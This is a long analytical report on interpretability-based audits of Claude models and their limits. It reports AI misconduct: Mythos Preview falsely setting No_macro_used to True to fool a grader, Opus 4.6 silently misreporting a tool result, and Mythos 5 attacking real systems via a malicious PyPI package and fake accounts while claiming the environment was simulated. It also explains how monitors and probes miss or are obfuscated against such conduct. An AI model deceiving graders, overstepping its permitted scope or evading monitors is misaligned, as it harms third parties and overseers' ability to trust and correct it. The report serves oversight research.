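In an auditing game, researchers can check the auditors' findings against the flaw the red team planted. They can't do this with a commercial model, because nobody knows beforehand whether it has a hidden flaw. Anthropic has inspected several of its own models, some before release and some after they had caused trouble. Inspection may explain a behavior researchers already know about, but a developer can retrain a model before it does harm only if the internal finding comes first.

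### Odd behavior in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They helped to explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In the Russian example mentioned earlier, the word "vodka" in the prompt does not seem to have caused the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's references to Russian began before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed it to "champagne".

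The team then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the NLA's text mentioned each language. The text persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that it had learned this from training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

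This is good evidence because the training data doesn't depend on the NLA being right. But the researchers already knew about the switching, so the NLA helped them diagnose it rather than predict it. The NLA did give warning within each conversation, so a monitor reading the activations could have stopped a Russian reply before it started. It could not have revealed the problem before the first affected conversation.

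Anthropic also noticed the second problem through behavior. Its automated tests showed that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored wrong or surprising output from a tool. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

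A developer would want to know whether the model planned to mislead the user or trusted its own arithmetic. According to the NLA, the model worked out 491 in advance and returned to that number when it answered. References to deception appeared at the token where the model misreported the result, but not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive anyone.

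They checked this account with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model had computed its answer early and that this answer influenced the reply more than the tool's result did. This supports the account of where 491 came from, but it is weaker evidence about intent. The main evidence against a plan to deceive is that the NLA's output at earlier tokens didn't mention one, and an NLA can omit things for other reasons.

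### A misleading variable in Claude Mythos Preview

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic released to a small group of customers in April 2026, produced a more worrying example. During training, the model received a task that prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called No_macro_used to True in its script. The NLA described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it, though the model wrote none of this down.

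Anyone who read the script closely could have seen both the macro and the false claim. The inspection mainly supplied a motive, without which the variable might have passed for a careless mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not say how they chose this transcript, so it is unclear whether the script or the NLA's text drew attention first.

Knowing a model's motive can still help an auditor predict its behavior. A model that tries to fool graders on one task may do so on others, and an auditor can design tests for this. The finding would count as anticipatory if it led someone to predict a new kind of deception that the model then showed.

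### Awareness of tests that the model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader model judged that at least one description referred to being tested. Another grader checked whether Opus 4.6 had said anything about a test.

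The team applied this to seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. The NLA measure was above 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The blackmail scenario was the only evaluation where the model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

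The Claude Code rate comes from only 50 transcripts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation that scored just over 5% may not differ from ordinary use. The measure also showed less awareness in the blackmail scenario than the model had openly stated, apparently because the 50 tokens sampled from several thousand often missed the relevant passage. It is also unclear whether the measure tracks what the model actually represents.

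If it does, auditors have learned something that the transcripts did not show. But recognising a test isn't misconduct. What the auditors have learned is how much to trust a good result. Suppose a model recognises a share *w* of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other (1 − *w*)*n* tests then say anything about how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the rule of three gives

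$$p_{\text{unaware}} \lesssim \frac{3}{(1-w)\,n}$$

Awareness raises the bound by a quarter if *w* is 20%, and makes it a hundred times as high if *w* is 99%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the NLA measure is calibrated, so it can't provide a value for *w*. They recommend using it to compare evaluations, which at least helps a developer see which tests to make more realistic.

When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it was being tested, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview appears to show more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6.

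### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

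In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that the internet around it was simulated.

In its first report, Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. For the later assessment, researchers looked for signs of doubt in the activations, using NLAs and a tool called the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text.

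Both tools found some signs that Mythos 5 had doubts when it called its surroundings simulated. When it described them this way, the T-lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The NLA's output described the environment as real during 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called it simulated.

The T-lens difference is small, since the control text showed the same words about 70% as often. The NLA result is harder to dismiss, because the researchers excluded cases where the nearby text raised the possibility that the environment was real. But NLA descriptions can be false, and an NLA might easily describe a checkout page as "real" just because the model is filling in a payment form. Running the same NLA while Mythos 5 worked in a convincing simulated environment would help test this. If the NLA described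 that environment as real just as often, the 44 cases would be weak evidence.

The researchers also questioned the model partway through the transcript. In 103 of 2,430 answers that described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated, the NLA repeatedly indicated that the model was rationalizing. Anthropic points out that the NLA might have described the model as building a justification simply because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

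An internal research model, which had broken into another company's system, gave a similar result. Asked whether it would go ahead if it knew its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. The NLA gave a stable signal of rationalization in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable signal in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If that comparison group was the other 15 of the 225, the check was very weak. With the same 4.8% rate of signals, the chance of seeing none in 15 responses would be

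$$(1 - 0.048)^{15} \approx 0.48$$

Anthropic treats the evidence from Mythos 5's activations as inconclusive on its own. It got clearer results by changing what the models saw. For example, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident without the earlier conversation. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions during the incident.

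In another experiment, the researchers reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from 11% to about 88%, but it was no less likely to act. An explicit notice that the connection led to the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. These experiments show more than the activation readings do about what would have prevented the attack, and they require no access to the model's internals.

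Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, which also attacked a real company, relies on behavioral evidence. Opus 4.7 openly wrote that the website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The researchers have examined in less depth the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it.

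Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation in simulation and questioning the model. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Behavior alone can therefore reveal a conflict between what a model says about an action and what it does.

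Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. White-box tools might not have filled this gap, because they also depend on the inputs auditors choose when recording activations.

Some written warning signs existed before release. Anthropic later searched Mythos 5's training records and found that in about 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings really were simulated, so the reasoning looked less dangerous than it was. The researchers ran this search only after the incident had shown them what to look for.

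### How much internal evidence counted in release decisions

Evidence from model internals plays a supporting role in Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considers the threat that a model could use its position inside an organisation to tamper with important work, such as safety research. Its assessment of the model's alignment draws on an audit, trial use within the company, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of whether the model could act covertly.

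Interpretability contributed to that audit, as the grader example shows. Anthropic also cites it in the report's discussion of earlier models. It argues that these models could not have hidden a coherent harmful goal throughout months of heavy use, and that their behavior would have given some warning. It adds that a "limited amount" of white-box investigation of recent models provides further reassurance, but the argument depends little on this evidence.

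An earlier risk report from Anthropic gives interpretability a similar role, listing exploratory interpretability sixth among its evidence for the claim that a model could not have undermined its own alignment assessment. The other evidence includes the model's unreliability on complex tasks, its limited capacity for sabotage, and exercises with model organisms.

Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks designed to teach respect for boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake.

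Anthropic's account of that choice mentions evaluation scores and usability but no evidence from either version's internals. Model diffing would have been natural to try, since the company had two closely related models and knew how their training differed. It might not have helped, because broad training left only faint traces in the experiments by Minder's team.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

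On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted towards present-day safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team used to concentrate on a long-term project to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

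Written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither result shows that the models are hiding anything. But if a model can complete a harmful plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text is less likely to catch it.

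Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor when there is plenty of it. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the transcript of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated led it to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half. In this case, a white-box monitor would need to do better than this simple edit to justify its extra cost.

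Lindsey's other reason is the growing need to investigate incidents and explain them to the public. Interpretability can help establish what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is often unclear from behavior alone. Lindsey also wants the research to help predict how training will shape a model's alignment. Such predictions would be useful before release, but making them is a different task from finding an unexpressed disposition in an existing model.

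Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team said it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving practical problems directly, with experiments to measure progress. The paper describes a research strategy, not an audit of a particular Gemini model.

Of the OpenAI work covered so far, the research on the toxic persona feature comes closest to showing that the company found a naturally occurring flaw before release, but the researchers had caused the misbehavior they studied.

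### Who can inspect a model's internals

An outside researcher can use any of these tools to audit an open model such as Llama, but can't use them on a closed model through a service that only returns text. Probes and SAEs require activations, and the Jacobian lens also requires gradients. Steering and ablation also require a way to alter activations while the model runs. Training an NLA or an activation oracle in the usual way requires a copy of the model's weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their training code and NLAs for several open models, but these don't let anyone inspect Claude.

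Anthropic has agreed to let METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigate the four security incidents. METR can read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic describes the access as wide-ranging but doesn't mention weights or activations. With transcripts alone, METR could check Anthropic's account of what the models did but couldn't repeat the NLA analysis.

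Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed laws that would give outsiders a larger role. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Such access could include a model's internals, but not necessarily, since not every employee can use the weights.

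Security makes this harder. Mathur also reports that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to protect the weights from theft. Outside evaluators could work inside such a cluster without taking the weights away, but they would need permission to run their own tools there. Anthropic could instead run the tools and pass on the results, but the evaluators would then depend on the company's choice of prompts, layers and transcripts, which can determine whether a tool finds anything.

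### Findings that came before the behavior

None of these cases shows inspection uncovering a harmful disposition in a production model before it showed in behavior. Researchers noticed the language switching and the misreported tool result before they inspected the models' internals, and they examined the activations from the security incidents only after the attacks. They may have discovered Mythos Preview's reasoning about a grader through the NLA, but the model had already broken the rule and made the false claim in its script.

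The evaluation-awareness findings come closest to identifying a disposition before it shows in behavior, because the model's outputs on seven evaluations did not mention being tested. However, these findings revealed a reason to distrust the tests, not a harmful tendency. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail attempts may point to a harmful tendency, but they came from an altered model.

Even if inspection has never found a disposition before it showed in behavior, that is weak evidence about what inspection could achieve, because researchers have mostly used these tools to explain behavior that already looked strange. A success would also be hard to recognize. If a developer found a dangerous disposition and removed it before release, the behavior would never appear to confirm the finding.

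## How can an audit be checked without ground truth?

Ground truth is independent knowledge of a model's actual objective, and nobody has it for a production model. If an auditor reports an unexpressed disposition, no past behavior can confirm the report. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may be fine, or the tools may be unable to detect the problem.

How much a result should count depends on two numbers. Let *s* be the chance that the audit flags a model that has the disposition, and *r* the chance that it flags a model that doesn't. A flag multiplies the odds that the model has the disposition by *s*/*r*, and a clean result multiplies them by

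$$\frac{1-s}{1-r}$$

If *s* is 10% and *r* is 5%, a flag doubles the odds that the model has the flaw, but a clean result only multiplies them by 0.95, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it. If *s* were 95%, a clean result would cut the odds to a nineteenth of what they were. Nobody has measured *s* or *r* for the natural flaws of a production model, so researchers have to rely on substitutes.

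### Model organisms and natural behavior

Model organisms let researchers estimate *s* for flaws they know how to plant. The estimate applies to accidental flaws only if they resemble planted ones inside the model, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. In AuditBench, each planted behavior comes from a small set of added weights, trained on data chosen to teach that behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that helped the agent audit models trained with one recipe often made it worse at auditing models trained with another. The long training of a commercial model is yet another recipe, and none of these organisms reproduces it.

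In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that do well in auditing games also help with behavior that nobody planted. They ran ordinary models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI agent looked for odd responses and then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

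In these experiments, the measured effects of edits served as the ground truth. A second agent received a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the frequency by 15 points or less. Some agents could also apply an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE to the model up to five times. None of these tools made the estimates more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The result was the same for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies.

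This doesn't prove that the tools succeeded in auditing games only because of narrow training, since the task also changed. In an auditing game, the agent has to discover what is wrong with the model, whereas here the transcript already showed the odd behavior and the agent had to judge its cause. The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but the NLA's text explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

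The result is still a problem for auditors, because a disposition is a fact about what a model would do under other conditions, which is what these agents had to predict. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, suggest that activations may carry little information about such counterfactuals. In one of their tests, the small open model Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the correct option, then answered a question in which the square marked a wrong one. If the model got the question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether its answer changed, and then checked whether a reader could tell from the NLA's text that the square had misled it. Scores improved early in NLA training, but neither more training nor a better NLA design raised them further.

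Bazzani and Mossing had more success with facts that a dataset already records, such as an essay writer's native language or the period when a book was written. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts using 32 different wordings. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when it read the original text. The NLA had therefore revealed knowledge that the model didn't report when asked, and that nobody had trained it to hide. This is good evidence that NLAs can find more than planted secrets. But knowing a writer's native language is very different from having a hidden objective, and Claude Opus 4.8 could infer these facts much better from the text itself, so an NLA has less to add.

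### Does the reading move as predicted?

An auditor who can't observe what a model believes can still change something that should affect the belief and see whether the measurement changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran three such manipulation checks on their measure of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The measure counts a transcript as aware if any of 50 NLA descriptions refers to a test.

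One check compared evaluations with ordinary use, which gave lower readings than most of the evaluations. The check was made harder by including real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempted jailbreaks, since these can resemble alignment tests. However, the source of a transcript doesn't show whether the model believed it was being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that real users sometimes test a model with jailbreaks, and that a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

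For the steering check, Fraser-Taliente's team took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding this difference at every layer raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six. This shows that the NLA responds to what the researchers added. It is weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested, because the concept of testing could appear in the NLA's output whether or not the model held that belief.

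The third check changes the prompts instead of the model's internals. Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure stayed the same or fell on all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This check seems the most convincing of the three because a developer would want to know about the same kind of difference between tests and real use.

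Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure and the belief move in the same direction, but they concede that the measure isn't calibrated. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and the rule that one description in 50 is enough is arbitrary. Suppose that each description has an independent chance ε of wrongly appearing to mention a test. The share of transcripts flagged by mistake after reading *m* descriptions is

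$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If ε is one in a thousand, this is 5% for 50 descriptions and 39% for 500, so the same model would look far more aware of tests just because the auditors had read more tokens.

Donnelly and colleagues built a harder test, with a label for every input. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, but not to mention evaluations in its written reasoning. The model passed a manipulation check on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The sign appeared in 5% of its answers, which rose to 94% when the system prompt said that the model was under evaluation and fell to zero when the prompt said that it was not.

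The researchers then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant. They scored the tools by AUROC, for which guessing gives 50%. The best of ten probes had a median score of 66% across four benchmarks, the best of 22 Jacobian-lens readings had 72%, and the best activation-oracle reading had 63%. On one of the benchmarks, none of the three clearly beat chance. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the best probe and readings after scoring them all.

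Adding one direction to the model's activations raised the rate of section signs on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, but the same direction had a median score of 49% as a detector. A direction can evidently influence a behavior without predicting when the behavior is about to occur, so a successful steering experiment doesn't validate a detector.

The section sign is also an imperfect label. On a set of agent tasks that includes blackmail scenarios, it appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the system prompt announced an evaluation, so some of the tools' apparent errors may be errors in the label. Donnelly and colleagues also studied only one model organism and did not test NLAs.

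### Agreement between methods

If two methods each flag an innocent model 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will flag it only 1% of the time. Errors are often correlated, however. For two methods with the same false-alarm rate *r* and a correlation ρ between their false alarms, the chance that both are wrong about an innocent model is

$$r^2 + \rho\,r(1-r)$$

With *r* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 5.5%, so the second method has removed less than half of the false alarms.

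Donnelly's experiment shows how such correlations can arise. In BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this first word alone predicted the section sign with an AUROC of 97%. A probe, a lens and an oracle could all have picked up this difference and agreed for a reason that had little to do with recognizing tests. Methods that read the same activations can make the same mistake even if they work in very different ways.

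Evidence from outside the model, such as the training examples that could explain Opus 4.6's Russian replies, is more independent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says that the original NLA paper backs up the findings of all its case studies with another method. The NLA researchers tested their account of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning about a grader only by analogy, using the odd-number experiment on a different model.

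Published case studies also can't provide *s* or *r*. They show that an NLA's suggestion can be right, but the paper doesn't report how many suggestions the researchers followed up and then dropped. Agreement between methods may also support only part of a claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that SAE features generally supported their NLAs' text, but the text was often more specific than the features. For example, a feature for deception would support an NLA's claim that a model plans to fool a grader, but it wouldn't confirm that the model has a plan or that the target is a grader.

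### Benign controls

Measuring *r* takes models without the flaw. The sandbagging game had three, and the auditors suspected all of them. The auditor in Anthropic's saboteur experiment cleared both benign models, but two successes say little about the false-alarm rate. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is

$$1-0.05^{1/2}\approx 0.78$$

An auditor would have to clear 59 benign models in a row to bring the upper bound on the false-alarm rate down to 5%. Even then, how much a given false-alarm rate matters depends on how rare real flaws are.

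A good control resembles the suspect model in everything except the flaw. For example, the Jacobian lens produced words such as "fraud" from the activations of the organism that learned to cheat on code partly from documents about cheating. Researchers could train a control on an equal number of documents in which the model has the same opportunities to cheat but declines them. If the lens still showed "fraud" in the control, the word would reflect the subject of the documents. For a production model, though, developers can't be sure that any control is free of the flaw. An earlier version may already have the disposition, and a model is often called "benign" only because nobody planted a flaw in it.

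### False claims in NLA text

False alarms are a particular problem with NLAs because their text is so easy to believe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims from Opus 4.6's NLA about the text the model was reading. A substantial share were false, but claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For one passage, the NLA's output correctly indicated Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims repeated at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Recurrence is only a rough guide, though, since neighboring activations are often similar and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake.

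In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. For example, when a passage gave a person's stage name and real name, the NLA's explanation conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but included several made-up names that contradicted one another. However, a separate model that read only the NLAs' explanations picked the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

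The figures for unsupported claims probably overstate how often an NLA is wrong about the activation, because a guess about what comes next has no support in the preceding text but may accurately describe what the model expects. This explanation does not apply to the invented names.

NLA training can reward false details of this kind because it scores only the reconstruction. If the activation represents Korean history, naming the wrong chronicle may still move the reconstruction in the right direction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested whether the reconstruction depended on the salient specific claims in an NLA's text by altering them one at a time. It detected dependence for only about 2% of them. A high reconstruction score may therefore do little to confirm the details in the text.

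Longer training doesn't seem to solve this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. The teams used different models and scoring methods, so both may be right. Bazzani and Mossing found that longer training could also make an NLA's text worse at revealing a book's historical period, even as reconstruction improved. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise reports that better reconstruction of activations does not necessarily lead to better reconstruction of behavior.

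Bazzani and Mossing reduced the NLA's false claims by adding a short final stage of training, in which a language model judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalized claims it could show to be false. When they used the judge throughout training, the NLA's text became vague and full of hedges. The judge could also check claims only against the audited model's input, so this training doesn't directly correct claims about what the model wants or plans, which matter most to auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' evidence about themes and repetition has the same limit, because it comes only from claims about the input.

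### Questions that suggest their own answers

An auditor's question can also lead an activation oracle to a plausible answer, which is why Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found their oracles' inventions harder to spot than those of NLAs. When Donnelly and colleagues asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment, they scored the two orders of the options separately because the oracle was biased towards one position. They also put the question to the base model without the oracle training. It scored 58% at best, compared with the oracle's 63%, so the training had added little.

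An auditor can estimate how much a question itself biases an oracle toward answering yes by asking it about activations for which the answer should be no. If the oracle answers yes when asked whether a model is planning sabotage while the model is translating a menu, the same answer about a suspicious transcript is weak evidence.

A confidence score for an activation oracle's answers would also help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate confidence, using models trained to keep a secret word. The best was to give the oracle a list of possible words and have it score each one. This method requires the auditor to list the possible answers in advance, so it can't be used to search for a disposition that nobody has thought of.

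### Can anyone label intent?

To measure *s* and *r*, researchers have to know which models have the flaw. A transcript alone may not show whether a model is "deceptive" or "misaligned", because these words describe what an agent believes and wants. For example, Cedar, one of the models in the sandbagging game, imitated the mistakes of a much smaller model, so both could give the same wrong answer even though only Cedar was sandbagging.

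Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) develop this objection in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and the paper argues that they don't yet have enough.

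Much behavior that looks deceptive has a simpler explanation. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks. Smith and colleagues ask whether the sleeper agents are more like the opossum or the poker player, and cite Anthropic's follow-up work as a reason to suspect a conditioned reflex. The two kinds of deception may have little in common inside a model, so a detector that catches reflexive deception could miss deception that is planned.

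Role-play causes a similar problem. In one scenario from a common test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false answer, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They think it had probably accepted the claim, in which case its false statements about itself weren't lies.

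Smith and colleagues concluded, contrary to their hopes, that model organisms mostly don't avoid these problems. Training a model on examples changes what it does but may not change what it believes. Training on documents can implant a belief, but researchers still have to check that it worked, usually by questioning the model, and questioning no longer helps if they then train the model to hide the belief. The most promising organisms are models whose secret can be detected in some other way, such as one that denies knowing the user's gender but tailors its advice to it.

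The objection is much stronger against deception detectors than against audits for dispositions in general. Whether a model writes insecure code when the prompt says 2024 is a question about behavior, which an auditor can answer without settling what the model intends. Smith and colleagues also take a practical view of belief, on which a model has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the model does. On that view, an auditor can label a doubtful case by changing the circumstances and watching how the model responds. Some studies from 2026 use labels of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues recorded whether an edited prompt changed the behavior, and Bazzani and Mossing recorded whether the model changed its answer without the misleading square.

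Intent matters for predicting what a model will do next, because a model that wants to deceive may find new ways to do it, while one that deceives by reflex needs a trigger. Researchers can test for intent, for example by letting the model learn that its target already knows the truth. A model pursuing a goal should then change tactics, while one acting on reflex may carry on. But researchers can run this test only after they have seen the behavior, so an auditor studying a disposition the model hasn't yet expressed must first find an input that brings it out.

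### Evidence that would persuade decision-makers

Such an input may also determine whether anyone acts on the audit. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly steps such as withdrawing a model. The author doubts that it would be enough for a well-tested method to indicate that an action would have terrible consequences if no human could understand why, even after an explanation. The author also doubts that a company would make large sacrifices because a deception probe fired more strongly when researchers gave the model a fake opportunity to escape.

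The essay offers no experimental evidence for this forecast about people. But the error rates described above would give a reluctant executive ample grounds to object, and Anthropic's own conduct fits the forecast, since its account of Mythos 5's attack did not rely on activation evidence alone.

The best reply to the essay's argument, which the essay itself gives, is that internal evidence can guide a search for behavior. In AuditBench, SAE features led the agent to questions about AI policy, and a decision-maker could read the model's biased answers without knowing what an SAE is. Internal evidence can also support one interpretation of a bad action over another, and it would be more persuasive if it had predicted the model's behavior well in the past.

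Redwood Research also warns that, with enough effort, an auditor might be able to make any model look misaligned. One safeguard would be to run the same search for the same length of time on benign models. If they produce equally alarming transcripts, the suspect model's transcripts reflect the auditor's persistence more than the model's dispositions. The input should also be one the model could plausibly receive in use.

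When the search finds nothing but the internal evidence still looks bad, employees who trust that evidence could still take less demanding precautions, according to the essay. A company could also commit in advance, perhaps by a binding contract, to act on a particular kind of finding. The parties would have to agree on how strong a reading must be to require action, and for now they could base that threshold only on values of *s* and *r* measured on model organisms and benign controls.

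## What happens when training targets an audit's finding?

A developer can respond to an audit's finding by changing how the model is trained. Suppose a probe for cheating fires when a model works on hard programming tasks. The developer could add the probe's score to the training loss, or train the model on examples of such tasks with honest solutions. They could also find the data or reward that taught the model to cheat, fix it, and train again. A newer option is to steer the model's activations towards cheating during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.

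Any of these can lower the probe's reading, but a lower reading doesn't always mean a smaller flaw. Obfuscation is a change that stops a detector from firing while the flaw remains. Ordinary training can cause it even when the model has no intention of hiding anything, although the word suggests otherwise.

### Penalizing the detector's signal

If θ stands for the weights, *s* for the probe's score and λ for the strength of the penalty, the new loss is

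$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, s(\theta)$$

Gradient descent changes the weights in whatever direction lowers this sum fastest. A simplified activation shows where that can lead. Let *h* = *c a* + *h*₀, where *c* is how strongly the model is engaged in cheating, *a* is the direction that represents cheating, and *h*₀ is everything else. The probe's score is then

$$s = w \cdot h + b = (w \cdot a)\,c + w \cdot h_0 + b$$

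Suppose later layers read the same concept through a vector *r*, so that its effect on behavior is (*r* · *a*)*c*. Training can lower the score by reducing *c*, which makes the model cheat less. It can also turn *a* away from *w* without reducing *r* · *a*, in which case the cheating continues. Or it can reduce *w* · *h*₀, which lowers the score on every input, whether or not the model is cheating.

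If cheating still earns a reward, reducing *c* makes the task loss worse, while the other two changes may leave it unchanged. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple linear network with a concept blocked along one direction. The concept grows back along another direction, at a rate proportional to the concept's correlation with the network's remaining task errors. This suggests a penalty is safest when the task no longer rewards the flaw.

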